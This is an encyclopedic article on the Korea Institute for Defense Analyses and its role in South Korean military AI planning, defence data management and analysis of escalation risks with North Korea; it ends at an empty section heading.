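# The Korea Institute for Defense Analyses (KIDA) and Military AI

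## What KIDA is and how its research reaches the defence ministry

The Korea Institute for Defense Analyses (KIDA, 한국국방연구원) is a government-funded research institute in Seoul that studies defence policy for South Korea's Ministry of National Defense. Its analysts work on strategy, North Korea, manpower, budgets and the choice of weapons, and now also study how the armed forces should adopt artificial intelligence. KIDA provides advice, much of which stays within the government, and does not build or buy weapons.

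The Korean government founded KIDA in 1979, according to *Korea Institute for Defense Analyses*, an entry in On Think Tanks' directory of policy institutes. The Agency for Defense Development, the state's weapons developer, opened an attached Defense Management Institute on 10 January of that year, according to its chronology (2024). That institute is probably KIDA's forerunner, since the year and the subject both fit, although the chronology entry does not mention KIDA.

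KIDA has its own statute, the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses Act. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI), which publishes Korean laws in English, lists it among 96 laws and decrees under the defence ministry. KIDA's recruitment notice, *2026년도 상반기 정기 채용공고* (2026), describes the institute as funded by state contributions and intended to help make defence policy rational.

KIDA says it carries out more than 200 research projects a year. An undated second directory entry, On Think Tanks' *Korea Institute for Defence Analyses*, puts the number at "over 150".

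### The research centres and where AI sits

The Ministry of National Defense's *2018 Defense White Paper* lists KIDA's duties. KIDA studies the security environment, military strategy, the build-up of forces, weapon selection, manpower and the management of defence technology, and it develops policy alternatives. It also advises on "informatization", the Korean government's word for moving defence work onto computer systems. The *2020 Defence White Paper* gives much the same list. The 2018 list has no entry for AI, but KIDA seems to have added the subject to its existing work on informatization. The job descriptions (*직무기술서*) for its 2026 hiring round place the AI policy post under "AI and informatization research".

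In July 2026, KIDA's English website listed seven research units, which cover security and strategy, military analysis and planning, human resources, defence resources, acquisition and requirements, information systems, and defence data. Several of these units deal with AI, and their job descriptions show that they handle it differently.

The security and strategy centre has an Emerging Security office, which covers AI, cyber, space and maritime threats. KIDA wanted a candidate for the office's 2026 vacancy who had a doctorate in a field such as international politics or military studies and could identify why armed forces resist innovation and how to overcome that resistance. The centre also has offices for the Korean peninsula and for nuclear security, so its North Korea researchers work alongside those who study emerging technology.

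A separate Defence AI Policy Research Office, which has an AI and data team, does the work closest to government planning. The analyst it was recruiting would draft medium- and long-term AI strategy, develop a staged road map, and study the rules and governance needed to adopt AI early. The analyst would also track what other countries do and give technical advice on military information systems. KIDA asked for a master's degree in computing, data science or industrial engineering for this post. The July 2026 list of units on KIDA's website has no entry under the office's name.

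The acquisition and requirements centre evaluates weapons programmes. One group models how much a weapon would add to military capability and which programmes should come first. Another examines whether a programme's size, cost and method make sense, including whether South Korea should develop the item or buy it abroad. KIDA expects its feasibility analysts to know some AI, but it lists AI alongside statistics and optimisation, so it could equally mean AI as a tool for the analysts or as a subject they study.

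The hiring numbers are a rough guide to KIDA's priorities. Five of the eleven research vacancies in that round were for assessing weapons programmes, and one was for defence AI policy. The AI post was on an open-ended contract outside the regular research staff.

### KIDA beside ADD, DAPA and KRIT

South Korea has several defence bodies with similar names, and readers easily credit one with another's work.

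The Agency for Defense Development (ADD), founded in 1970, develops the technology. ADD says its fields include missiles, ground weapons, drones, surveillance, command and control, and space. The ministry opened a centre inside ADD to oversee defence AI development (The Korea Times, *Korea launches research center in defense artificial intelligence*, 2024). KIDA had received a data analysis centre the year before (Bae, *Force Development for Defense Data in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, 2024).

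The Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA) buys the weapons. President Roh Moo-hyun's government launched it in 2006 as part of a defence reform; until then, a procurement office directly under the ministry had bought them (김, 2026, *현직 청장들의 잇단 파격 발탁*). DAPA has since taken on other duties, including certifying military aircraft as airworthy and protecting defence technology.

The fourth body, the Korea Research Institute for Defense Technology Planning and Advancement (KRIT), started work in 2021 and plans which technologies the country should pursue. KRIT, not KIDA, issued the country's first road map for defence AI. According to Majumdar, in *South Korea outlines AI plans for defence*, the map identifies 272 core AI technologies for 30 military systems in areas such as surveillance, command and control, ground sensors and cyber security. KRIT intended ministries, defence institutions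 and research institutes, in principle including KIDA, to use the map when planning equipment. KRIT also helps distribute research funding. In *2025년 국방핵심기술 과제공모 안내* (2025), UNIST's copy of a call for proposals, DAPA and KRIT jointly invite bids for basic research and international projects, and DAPA's guidelines rule out applied research for that year. KRIT's third head, a retired brigadier general, had previously run communications, robot and ground-vehicle programmes at DAPA, according to 오 (2026), in *국방기술진흥연구소장에 조훈희 前 방사청 기동사업부장*.

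For a surveillance drone that recognises vehicles by itself, KRIT would put the recognition technology on its map and look for researchers to fund, and ADD might develop it. KIDA would assess whether the forces need the drone and whether its price is reasonable, and DAPA would sign the contract. Real programmes do not always follow this order, and the division of responsibilities can change. In October 2024 the ministry planned to take over DAPA's technology policy and supervise ADD and KRIT directly, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of National Defense 2nd Vice Minister Appointment to Be Decided*. The opposition objected that this went against the purpose of having DAPA and refused to help pass the bill.

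### What "military AI" covers

Much of the argument about military AI turns on where the last human decision falls.

Decision-support software sorts information or proposes an action, and a person decides. ADD describes its command-and-control work roughly this way, as systems that judge early and propose the best response. AI inside a weapon does a narrower job after a person has chosen the target, such as helping a missile tell a ship from a decoy or keeping a drone on course when satellite navigation fails. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

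The same software can be used in all of these. One image-recognition model can flag a truck on an analyst's screen, guide a missile to a truck that an operator has marked, or select the truck and trigger the attack. The presence of AI in a programme therefore does not settle whether the weapon is autonomous. Human approval does not settle it either, because an officer with a few seconds to approve a recommended shot, and no other information about what is in the air, formally makes the decision but may have little basis for it.

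A KIDA study of military data or of a drone's cost is work on military AI in the broad sense, but that alone does not make it work on autonomous weapons.

### From commission to publication

The light aircraft carrier that South Korea considered in 2021 shows how a KIDA study feeds into a decision. Asia Business Daily's *ADD, Establishment of Missile Research Institute for Hyunmoo-4 Development* gave the timetable for two studies of the ship. The Korean Association of International Politics, an academic body, had 100 million won and until October to examine how the ship would operate and whether the country needed it. KIDA was to assess the total cost in a feasibility study. Discussions on that study would begin in May, and KIDA would finish by August so that the result was ready before the government sent its budget to the National Assembly. DAPA would then report the interim and final results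 of both studies to the Assembly.

KIDA would finish checking the price about two months before the academics finished studying whether the ship was necessary, which is a slightly odd order. The dates also show why a feasibility study carries more weight than an ordinary policy paper. The study has a fixed place in the budget calendar, and legislators hear the result.

KIDA also supports the ministry in less formal ways. Its strategy staff help with policy-making and strategic planning, and its AI staff advise on policies and information-system projects while they are under way. This advice may leave no report that an outsider could request. The Assembly also has some oversight of this work, since KIDA's administrative staff handle parliamentary audits and committee requests for documents.

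KIDA runs background checks on the people it intends to hire. The defence ministry's security directive governs entry to the building, so job candidates must complete paperwork before they come for an interview. KIDA's administrative staff manage classified documents and secure storage media.

The public sees only a selection of KIDA's research. In 2019 the institute launched the KIDA Brief, a series of short summaries of the main findings and recommendations from some of its projects. In July 2026 its English front page displayed five Briefs, all from 2023, on air force maintenance depots, the cyber workforce, the three-axis system (South Korea's plan for striking, intercepting and retaliating against North Korean missiles), the cost of logistics contracts, and joint command and control. None of the titles mentions AI. The page had shown the same five in November 2025 and March 2026. It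 is not a full archive, so five is not the total number of Briefs. But at 200 projects a year, KIDA would have carried out about 400 in 2024 and 2025, and the page showed no Briefs from either year.

KIDA writes the ROK Defense Policy Newsletter for Korea specialists and for what it calls "policy customers overseas", including members and staff of the US Congress. Eight issues came out between March and December 2025, on subjects from arms exports to North Korean drones. Given that readership, the newsletter partly serves to explain South Korean concerns to an ally, and it is unlikely to contain criticism of the ministry.

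KIDA also publishes an English-language academic journal and holds public events, such as the Hongneung Defense Forum, which *한국국방연구원, '홍릉국방포럼 2026' 오늘 개최* (오, 2026) covered in June 2026. Its researchers also publish elsewhere under their own names. *Development Direction of the Military Intelligent Platform Infrastructure* (Pyeon and Kim, 2022) is a conference paper on the computing platform meant to carry the military's data and AI services. It shows what two KIDA employees thought and were free to print, but it does not commit the institute, let alone the ministry. Articles by outside scholars in KIDA's journal do not commit them either. A ministry decision that resembles a KIDA paper may have had another source.

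### Access and independence

On Think Tanks has two entries for KIDA, one giving its affiliation as "Independent" and the other as "Government". James Madison University's *Korea Institute for Defense Analyses (KIDA)* also lists it as a government organisation. Each label has some basis. KIDA has its own Act and is not a department of the ministry, but the state funds it and the ministry is its main reader.

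Because KIDA is close to the ministry, its analysts with clearance can work from real force plans and cost figures, which a university critic may have to guess at. They can also object before the money is committed. These advantages matter more than usual for military AI, because outsiders cannot easily judge a system whose training data and test results are secret.

KIDA depends on the state for its budget and on ministry rules for access to its own premises. Any effect of this dependence on its research is hard to document, because KIDA publishes summaries of only some of its work. An analyst who concluded that a favoured AI programme was a waste could say so inside the system, and the public might never learn of it. This does not prove that KIDA softens its findings, but it makes the lack of published criticism weak evidence that its analysts have none.

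The clearest documented friction is at ADD. Yang's *The Future of ADD, Appointed Director After 6 Months* explains that the President appoints the director for three years, on the defence minister's recommendation and after the ministry's personnel committee has deliberated. Yang also reported a view, inside and outside the military, that political battles had "mangled" the post. In August 2026 the ministry removed ADD's director, Lee Geon-wan, who had taken office under the previous president, Yoon Suk Yeol, about eight months before the end of the term (뉴스토마토, *국방부, 윤석열정부 임명 국방과학연구소장 해임*, 2026). The ministry said DAPA's inspectors had found breaches of the law on public institutions. A committee under the vice minister had heard Lee's side nine days before the removal.

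The case applies to KIDA only by analogy. The official ground for the removal was misconduct, not unwelcome research, and KIDA has its own Act, so ADD's appointment procedure does not show who chooses KIDA's president. The case does show that the ministry can remove the head of a defence research body mid-term, and the head of any institute that depends on the ministry's goodwill will be aware of that.

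The carrier study suggests a more practical safeguard, which is to split the review between KIDA and outside academics. Academics from outside the ministry examined whether the ship was needed, KIDA examined its cost, and the Assembly was due to hear about both. A large AI programme could be reviewed the same way, but the advice KIDA gives while the ministry is still drafting an AI policy does not get this outside check.

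## KIDA's part in planning AI forces and managing military data

### Why the ministry turned to AI

South Korea's defence ministry expects to run short of soldiers. In its concept paper *국방혁신 4.0* (2022), the ministry counted 290,000 men aged 20 in 2021 and projected 244,000 for 2030 and 135,000 for 2040. A reform that started in 2006 had aimed to cut the standing forces to 500,000 by 2022. The ministry expects the present conscription system to fill only 350,000 to 365,000 places in 2040.

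The ministry's other main reason is North Korea, whose nuclear weapons, missiles and cyber attacks it expects to become more advanced and varied. It also acknowledges that the 2006 reform made the forces smaller but did much less to replace troops with better technology.

Defense Innovation 4.0 is the Ministry of National Defense's response. The government announced the basic plan in March 2023, according to Kim's *Analysis of the current status of development of core technologies for defense* (2023). The "4.0" refers both to the "fourth industrial revolution" and to the plan being the fourth major defence reform since the 1980s. The ministry's English summary, *「Defense Innovation 4.0」Fostering Robust Armed Forces of AI Science and Technology*, lists five fields of reform: countering North Korean nuclear weapons and missiles, military strategy, advanced weapons, force structure and training,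 and the system for research and procurement. The 2022 concept paper covered North Korea's missiles under advanced weapons rather than in a separate field. The ministry divides the work into periods ending in 2027, 2032 and 2040.

The ministry's fifteen-year plan for defence science and technology, *국방과학기술혁신 기본계획 2023-2037* (2023), sets a separate timetable for AI. Within about five years, the ministry wants systems that detect targets, and within fifteen, systems that combine and analyse several kinds of information. After that, it wants software that supports a commander by proposing the best course of action but does not make the decision.

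The timetable for unmanned vehicles and robots goes further, from supporting tasks to working alongside crewed systems and, after fifteen years, carrying out missions autonomously. The ministry defines autonomy here to include planning a mission, dividing tasks among robots and choosing routes, but does not specify who would select the targets.

In 2023 the ministry put AI's share of defence research and development spending at about 2%, and aimed to raise it to 5% in 2025 and 10% in 2030. The research budget that year was 5.15 trillion won, 2% of which is roughly 100 billion won. AI was not among the five best-funded of the ministry's ten priority fields in 2022, and the ministry wrote that both AI and space needed more money. The research budget also covers the running costs of KIDA, ADD and the state agency that checks the quality of military equipment, which together came to 841 billion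 won in 2023.

### What KIDA contributed to the plans

The ministry formed a task force for the 2023–2037 plan in November 2021. Its members included KIDA, ADD, KRIT, DAPA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the armed services, and the science and industry ministries. It held seven working meetings between February and August 2022. During those months the planners chose 30 technologies in ten fields, with help from military, industrial and academic experts. Four of the 30 are in AI: recognising and judging events on the battlefield, supporting command decisions, supplying and maintaining forces, and a shared platform for building AI. The ministry finalised the plan in April 2023.

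A seat on this task force mattered because DAPA bases its yearly technology plans on the resulting plan. But the seat is weak evidence of KIDA's influence, because the published plan lists the members without recording who proposed what. The ministry assigned none of the plan's 41 detailed tasks to KIDA, dividing them among itself, DAPA, the Joint Chiefs and the services.

More is known about KIDA's work on command and control, the systems through which commanders receive information and give orders. It includes an analysis of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the US Department of Defense created in June 2022 by merging its AI centre, digital service, chief data officer and a data analysis platform. In *AI 시대 미국 국방부 '최고 디지털 및 인공지능 사무소(CDAO)'의 등장과 역할 변화*, 장 and 최 (2026) name KIDA as one of two institutes that have led the Korean discussion of this office. They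 write that KIDA examined the office in the context of the American project to link command and control across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, and treated it as the main body for spreading data and AI through the department. They cite an August 2025 article, signed by three authors, that recommends improvements to South Korea's command system.

장 and 최, who work at a state AI safety institute, object that Korean studies mostly present the American office as a model and look at single programmes instead of the whole. They want South Korea to have one body in charge of defence AI. Their criticism helps to justify their own study, but the Pentagon did put its data and AI staff in one office, while South Korea placed its data centre in KIDA and its AI centre in ADD.

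One article that links KIDA to command and control probably describes ADD's work instead. The Asia Business Daily's *'Military Commanders' Equipped with Artificial Intelligence Coming Soon*, a 2020 article in English translation, credits KIDA in its subheading with a strategy for "intelligent" command and communications, but its opening tag and entire text credit ADD. The work described is also the kind ADD does, including radio equipment for new frequency bands, networks for drone swarms, and software that drafts operational plans. The two institutes have similar Korean names, so the most likely explanation is a translation error.

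### The data centre inside KIDA

KIDA's most concrete role in military AI is in data. According to Bae, a scholar at the Korea National Defense University, the ministry came to care about data because only the military can supply the examples from which a military AI system learns. The forces can get algorithms from open sources, and Bae expects powerful chips to become easier to buy. Many of the AI projects that the forces began in the early 2020s concentrated on algorithms, and the staff discovered during the work that they lacked usable data.

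The ministry's first AI strategy, in December 2020, treated data as one part of the AI effort. On 31 December 2021 the ministry issued a directive on managing and using defence data, which gave officials a policy basis for handling data from its creation. A year later the ministry drew up a road map of the datasets it wanted. The vice minister chaired the first meeting of a data management committee, which declared data a "strategic asset".

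The ministry then set up the Defense Data Analysis Center in KIDA on 30 January 2023. The centre plans, analyses and manages defence data, and serves as secretariat to the working groups of officials, officers and civilians under the committee. Bae, drawing on interviews with ministry officials, describes how a new dataset gets approval:

1. The centre gathers proposals, using the road map as its guide.
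2. It checks the proposals against set criteria and ranks them.
3. It compares the ranking with the budget and drafts a list of datasets to start.
4. A working group reviews the list.
5. The committee under the vice minister decides.
6. The centre enters the result in the road map.

KIDA's staff therefore handle four of the six steps, while the ministry makes the formal decision. This gives KIDA a good deal of influence for an advisory institute, because a committee of senior officials will probably change only a few entries on a ranked and costed list. But no public record compares the centre's lists with the committee's decisions, so it is unclear how often the committee overrules KIDA.

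In June 2024 the ministry expanded the committee's role to cover AI as well as data. The committee now reviews which AI projects the forces need and how well they have worked. KIDA is represented at vice-president level, alongside ADD, KRIT, DAPA, the services and the Joint Chiefs.

### From the unit to the weapon

Military data has to pass through several hands before it is of any use to an AI system.

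The problems start when units collect data. The forces keep personnel, supply and ammunition records in separate systems with different structures. Bae cites the army's combat training centre, which had plenty of recorded data but no labels to show what each number meant, so nobody could train a model on it. Staff have since begun converting it. Units also destroy classified records, including possible training data, when their protection period ends.

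By April 2024 the ministry had finished the first phase of a shared platform for storing data and building AI. It ran on the ordinary defence network and held only unclassified data. Staff still had to carry some data to it on portable drives. Each unit also prepared data for its own purposes. The lack of a common structure made it hard to compare, for example, the firepower of tanks, ships and aircraft. The ministry was planning a second phase for the networks that carry classified operational data, where each service has its own command system.

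A service that wants to build a dataset checks whether the contents are secret and writes a protection plan, which the Defense Counterintelligence Command reviews. The command then inspects the arrangements before the dataset is complete. Bae considers the rule separating military networks from the internet a bigger obstacle. It prevents outsiders from reaching the data and anyone from moving it out, so analysts can use only the software and computers already inside.

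Some data also needs de-identification, the removal of details that would reveal a person or a unit. Bae does not treat this as a separate stage and focuses on controlled access. One example is a "safe zone" that a government agency already runs for health data, where companies can train AI models but cannot take the data away. A ministry working group was studying a defence version. Bae proposes going further in three steps. Companies would first work at encrypted terminals in restricted rooms, later connect from anywhere through a private link, and finally process military data in commercial clouds that check a user's permission at every request. Bae argues that the US military already works this way. Bae also accepts the main argument for caution, that even excellent data does harm if an enemy sees it, because it exposes the forces' weaknesses.

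A shortage of data has hindered some military AI projects. In 2021 and 2022 the navy tried to build a dataset for recognising ships but had too few photographs of North Korean vessels. The project team generated three-dimensional substitutes, but the resulting data was very inaccurate. People also had to label the images by hand, which was slow and introduced errors, and the project never got as far as training and using a model. A project to predict demand for spare parts had too few recorded breakdowns to learn from. Software that reads soldiers' X-rays did better because military hospitals had a lot of X-rays.

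A shortage of data also undermines testing before a system enters service. Bae reports that some weapon systems passed their tests on artificial data and then performed poorly with the forces' real data. Such tests give commanders false confidence, which may be worse than having no AI system.

Collecting data from front-line units is still the weakest step. Shim Seung-bae, who chairs the defence and security subcommittee of the national AI strategy committee, said in a November 2026 speech that data was piling up in these units but that there were too few channels for sending it to service headquarters or AI teams (김, 2026, *심승배 국가AI전략위 국방안보분과장 "독파모, 군에서도 쓰게 해야"*). Bae had described much the same problem two years earlier. KIDA's centre can give a dataset top priority, but the services still have to build it and hand it over.

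### The AX hubs and the missing law

The government's AI action plan of February 2026 makes AI-based defence one of twelve strategic areas. Each ministry sends a chief AI officer of vice-ministerial rank to a council under the president's senior secretary for AI.

The most visible results so far are five "defence AX hubs", where the forces and companies develop AI together. AX is the Korean government's shorthand for "AI transformation". The ministry opened the first hub on 12 October 2026 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, according to *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (Jhoo, 2026). Ajou University helps run it, and its staff will train robots to clear mines, dispose of explosives and detect dangerous chemicals. The hub in Yongsan, in central Seoul, will use classified data for command and control. Daejeon will work on AI agents,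 Busan on maritime logistics, and Yangjae on automatic target recognition for the air force.

All five hubs had opened by mid-November. A company can ask any hub for data from any service, so a firm near Pangyo need not travel to Busan for naval data. But Shim said officials were still preparing to supply the data and writing the catalogue of what companies could request. They were also sorting military information into what must stay inside the forces and what a commercial cloud may process, and Shim warned against marking everything secret. Neither Jhoo nor 김 mentions a KIDA role in the hubs.

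The legal basis for defence AI is also late. Under Defense Innovation 4.0, the Ministry of National Defense committed to establishing a legal and institutional basis for defence AI and to opening the Defense AI Center in 2024. The centre opened on time, but the defence AI bill was still pending on 13 November 2026, when Shim said the ministry and the National Assembly were trying to pass it by the end of the year.

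The ministry's 2020 AI strategy already included ethical standards for defence AI, which it combined with stronger cyber security in the last of its thirteen main tasks. Bae lists the task but doesn't say who was to write the standards. In March 2026, 장 and 최 were still recommending ethical controls and safety assurance for South Korean defence AI, along with a system shared with allies for certifying data and models. KIDA's centre is the secretariat for the data working groups, which do some of the practical work on reliability. One group sets standards for data quality and for judging whether a dataset is ready to use. Given the systems that passed tests on artificial data, these standards may improve safety as much as a statement of principles would.

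### Five years to buy, six months to update

Even with good data, the forces would struggle to buy AI quickly. Shim said that DAPA's "rapid" research and development programme takes five years at best. The goal for 2030 is to update military software at least every six months. Shim thought this was too slow. An early draft had set the limit at three months, and Shim now leaned towards one month or less.

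The two figures do not strictly conflict, because DAPA could take five years to buy a drone and then update its software twice a year. But a developer who stops changing the AI model early in a five-year project delivers one that is ten update cycles old, while a developer who keeps improving it needs permission to change a system that has already passed its tests. The ministry recognized this problem in its 2023–2037 plan, which proposed repeated rounds of development and separate testing procedures for AI. Three years later, Shim was still asking for faster ways to put retrained models into service.

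Shim's main proposal on procurement is to link trials to contracts. Several companies would test their technology with the armed forces, officials would narrow the selection based on the results, and the successful companies would receive follow-on orders. At present, a company whose product succeeds in a field test may still have no way to sell it to the military. The change would require new legislation, including an amendment to the law on state contracts.

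Shim also wants quicker results from the government's project to build a Korean general-purpose AI model. The next version is due in early 2027, and Shim wants the forces to start adapting it to military work at once, so that soldiers have a military AI assistant on the internal network in the first half of that year. The forces would rent private data centres until their own is ready. An assistant for office work is a sensible first step, because developers can train it on unclassified documents and its mistakes are easier to catch. It would do little for the command and target-recognition projects at Yongsan and Yangjae, which depend on operational data that the services have yet to gather and label.

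## AI, North Korea and the US alliance in the work of KIDA's analysts and journal

In *South Korean Military-AI Integration*, Suon Choi (2026) warns that the command and target-recognition systems the ministry wants could make a war with North Korea more likely, including a nuclear one. Choi is a research fellow at KIDA and has advised the ministry on defence innovation. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), a Seoul-based organisation concerned with nuclear risk, published the policy brief in March 2026. The views in it are her own, not KIDA's.

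Choi expects military AI to improve surveillance, target recognition and command decisions, and so to strengthen deterrence. Shin, another KIDA analyst, favored military AI more single-mindedly in September 2024. According to Korea Pro, Shin thought it critical to adopt AI quickly because the forces were bound to shrink. Another expert in the same article preferred to start slowly, in areas where the forces already had data.

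### What AI adds to the three-axis system

The three-axis system is South Korea's conventional answer to North Korea's nuclear weapons. Kill Chain is its plan to strike before launch, and Korea Air and Missile Defense (KAMD) is meant to intercept missiles in flight. Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation (KMPR) threatens a large-scale missile attack in response to a North Korean one. According to a report from APLN and the European Leadership Network, KMPR would also target the North's leaders to disable their command.

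The South Korean Ministry of National Defense wants an "intelligent" version of this system. In *Defense Innovation 4.0*, it promises to use AI and other new technology to expand the system "to an overwhelming extent", and to create a strategic command.

Choi describes a role for AI in each part. For Kill Chain, algorithms would identify and track several launchers at once, and drones and robots would help find and attack them. The aim is to decide on a strike sooner and with fewer mistakes. For missile defence, software would combine readings from different sensors, filter out false alarms, predict where a missile is heading and assign an interceptor to it. For retaliation, AI would keep the target list current, help commanders choose from it and assess the damage afterwards, so that North Korea would not doubt that the response would come quickly.

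Choi takes these goals from a 2022 article in the armed forces' newspaper. The AI already in service is more limited. At the 22nd Infantry Division and other front-line units, software analyses surveillance footage of the border, partly to replace sentries.

Choi also declines to say whether AI favours the attacker or the defender. AI can identify targets and match weapons to them faster than people can, which both attackers and defenders need. This position is sensible in general but less reassuring in Korea, where software that tracks a launcher so that a defensive battery can prepare can also guide a strike aircraft to it. North Korea cannot see which use the South intends, so a purely defensive improvement may frighten it about as much as an offensive one.

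### False alarms

Choi's most basic worry is that imperfect AI makes wrong predictions, which could lead to escalation that nobody intended.

An invented example shows how serious the problem can be even with good software. Suppose sensors raise 10,000 alerts about North Korean launchers, and 100 of them concern real launch preparations. The software correctly flags 95 of those 100 (95%), but it also wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900 (5%). An officer who had heard that the software was "95% accurate" might believe all 590 warnings, when only about 16% of them are true.

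If a second system with the same error rates reviewed those 590 warnings, it would confirm about 90 true ones and 25 false ones, so 78% of the confirmed warnings would be real. But the two systems together would miss about ten real preparations in a hundred instead of five. The benefit also depends on the two systems making different mistakes. A decoy that fools one may well fool the other, especially if engineers trained both on the same few pictures.

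The 1% would change in a crisis. More of the alerts would probably be real, which would make the same software more trustworthy. But North Korea would also move launchers only to hide them, and from above that could look like preparation to fire.

Choi gives no error rates for South Korean systems and does not compare them with the analysts and older software they would replace. She needs that comparison to support her argument, because people raise false alarms too. The South Korean government is more optimistic, arguing in a 2025 submission to the United Nations that AI can reduce miscalculation and unintended escalation by improving the analysis of others' actions. Choi partly agrees, since she lists fewer false alarms among the goals for missile defence.

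Gaps in South Korea's military data are a reason to take her warning seriously. The navy lacked photographs of North Korean ships, and examples of real launch preparations are probably even rarer. The Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, July 7, 2026* (2026) assesses that North Korea is diversifying its missile launches to make them harder to intercept. Software that learned to predict flight paths from older missiles may therefore do badly against newer ones.

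### Speed and fragile networks

Choi also expects faster decisions to bring a faster start to hostilities, with less time for the two sides to communicate.

Whether speed has this effect depends largely on orders and training. Suppose a launcher needs thirty minutes to get ready. If analysts take twenty minutes to recognise what it is doing, the commander has ten left. If software recognises it in two, the commander has twenty-eight, and can either use the extra time to check the report and call Washington or fire at once. Kill Chain's stated aim is a quicker decision to strike, and there is a military reason for haste, because a mobile launcher may fire or disappear while the commander waits.

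Her last worry is that AI weapons depend on chips and communications networks, which makes them vulnerable to electronic warfare. If many units rely on one hub, an attack on it could paralyse the whole command system. North Korea might jam or strike such a hub for a limited purpose, but Seoul or Washington could mistake this for the start of an attempt to cripple their forces and respond much more strongly.

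Command networks had critical hubs long before AI, so this danger is only partly new. AI makes it worse if staff become unable to work without the software. Engineers can spread the processing over many sites, or put it inside each drone so that the drone needs no hub. But a drone that can keep operating after it loses its link will do so without human supervision.

Jae Hak Lee of the Korea National Defense University also warns of misperception caused by AI-enhanced cyberattacks, and recommends better protection for command and communications. Lee lists this misperception as one of four sources of instability in the North Korean nuclear crisis, along with local crises that spread, the mixing of nuclear with non-nuclear strategic weapons, and miscalculation in an arms race among several countries.

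### Why North Korea might use nuclear weapons early

Choi argues that AI could create what strategists call a "use it or lose it" problem for North Korea. If its leaders think that AI lets the South find and destroy their nuclear weapons before or after launch, and that they would have little time to react, they may escalate to nuclear use prematurely.

South Korea probably could not disarm the North. Yu and French argue in *South Korea's Three Axis Defense System Is in Trouble* (2023) that North Korea's arsenal is becoming more varied and better able to survive, which undermines both pre-emptive strikes and missile defence. They cite the North's claimed test of an undersea nuclear weapon. Even a few surviving weapons could do terrible damage. On this view, North Korea's leaders have little reason to panic, although AI could change the balance if it got good at finding hidden launchers.

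But North Korean leaders' beliefs matter more than the true odds, and the ministry has an interest in making its system look powerful. It promises "overwhelming" capability to deter North Korea, but that promise may also convince the North's leaders that they would lose their weapons in a war.

Even a frightened leadership can build more missiles, hide them better or put them at sea, all of which are much safer than starting a nuclear war. Early use becomes tempting only if the leaders are convinced a strike is coming anyway. AI therefore adds most to the danger during a severe crisis, when a false alarm on either side could convince them of this. In peacetime, it is more likely to lead to an arms race.

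Shahnawaz (2025), in *South Korea's Three-Axis Defence System*, fears both an arms race and instability from the three-axis system itself, and recommends diplomacy and arms control. Choi does not estimate how much of the risk comes from AI and how much already existed. Yu and French want South Korea to rely more on KMPR, which does not require finding every missile. But giving up pre-emption would not remove the risk, because North Korean leaders who expect to die in the retaliation have their own reason to shoot first if they think war is unavoidable.

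### Safeguards, crisis lines and border cameras

Choi wants South Korea and the United States to agree on safeguards for AI in their combined command, so that software does not set the pace of a conflict. She does not say what the safeguards should be. Useful rules might require a second source to confirm a launch warning before anyone acts on it, or let either ally switch off an automated function. Such rules would reduce the allies' own mistakes but would do less to calm North Korea, which could not check that the allies were following them.

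She also recommends crisis communication between Seoul, Washington and Pyongyang, "to whatever extent possible". A crisis line is cheap and addresses the loss of time to talk. But it works only if North Korea answers and believes what it hears, which it may not, because a government planning a surprise attack would also deny it.

Her most original suggestion is to use AI to monitor the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas. Accurate monitoring could prevent false alerts and show whether both sides were keeping an agreement, without intrusive inspections. But the two sides would first need an agreement to monitor, and North Korea would have to trust data from South Korean cameras or share control of them. The cameras could help prevent a border incident from escalating, but they would not show what a missile unit far from the border was doing.

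None of these proposals limits Kill Chain, although much of Choi's nuclear argument depends on it. She could have suggested keeping AI out of recommendations for pre-emptive strikes, for example. The ministry would probably object that this weakened deterrence, and North Korea could not verify it. Choi turns instead to international standards, which she hopes South Korea can promote through the REAIM summits on military AI.

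### OPCON transfer and the combined command system

Any safeguards would have to fit a command structure that is about to change. In a war, an American general would command South Korean forces through the Combined Forces Command. The transfer of wartime operational control (OPCON transfer) would put a South Korean general in charge. Choi gives 2028 as the target. *Fully Committed to Building an Advanced, Strong Military Trusted by the People* (2026), the South Korean Ministry of National Defense's account of its March report to the National Assembly's defence committee, describes the transition as on track.

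South Korea and the United States direct combined operations through the Allied Korea Joint Command and Control System, in use since 2015. Hanwha Systems, a South Korean defence company, won a 93.7 billion won contract in December 2025 to upgrade it. The new version will use AI to analyse the situation and will automate some decision support. Choi calls it South Korea's first AI-based command and control system. The forces hope to have it working by 2029.

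If both dates hold, the South Korean general will take over about a year before the new software is ready. That may be the better order, because the staff could learn their new roles on a familiar system. But officials might rush the testing to close the gap.

The allies also have to agree on what the software should treat as dangerous. In *Growing Divergence*, Do Young Lee (2025) argues that South Koreans have lost confidence in American protection because the two countries interpret North Korea's nuclear strategy differently and disagree about the response. Choi co-wrote *Nuclear for Nuclear?* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2024), on how Americans and South Koreans differ over deterring the North. A launch-warning system needs a threshold for issuing a warning. If American and South Korean officers would set it differently, whoever configures the software will settle part of that disagreement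 before a crisis begins.

The ministry also plans to expand cooperation with the United States on AI and on teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, according to Choi. The Korea Economic Institute's *The Future of U.S.-South Korea Defense Industry Cooperation on AI and Cybersecurity* recommends that the alliance move from South Korean dependence to a partnership between the two countries' industries. KIDA's newsletters discussed the alliance and extended deterrence in May 2025, and North Korea's view of US forces in the South in June 2026. Neither title mentions AI, and no public KIDA study sets out a plan for AI cooperation with the United States.

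### The 500,000 "war drones"

Choi writes in her brief that the ministry aims to develop "500,000 war drones", citing the ministry's work report of December 2025. The figure is almost certainly wrong, because the number appears to refer to soldiers.

The Kathmandu Post's *South Korean military to boost unmanned capabilities by training 500,000 drone warriors* (2025) describes a plan Defence Minister Ahn Gyu-back announced that September to give every soldier the chance to gain practical experience and a qualification in flying drones. The ministry set aside about 20.5 billion won for 2026. That is about 41,000 won, or roughly $30, for each of 500,000 people, which might pay for some training but not for a combat drone each.

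The ministry's drone target is much lower. Shim and Kim (2026) reported in *South Korea says it will train 500,000 'drone warriors'* that Ahn said in June the military would produce 110,000 drones by 2029, and that the ministry then corrected this to about 60,000. Some 11,000 of them were due in 2026. Choi's figure most likely comes from confusing "drone warriors" with "war drones" in translation. Her three routes to instability do not depend on the number, but readers who take it literally will overestimate the planned drone force by a factor of about eight.

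### North Korean drones and AI

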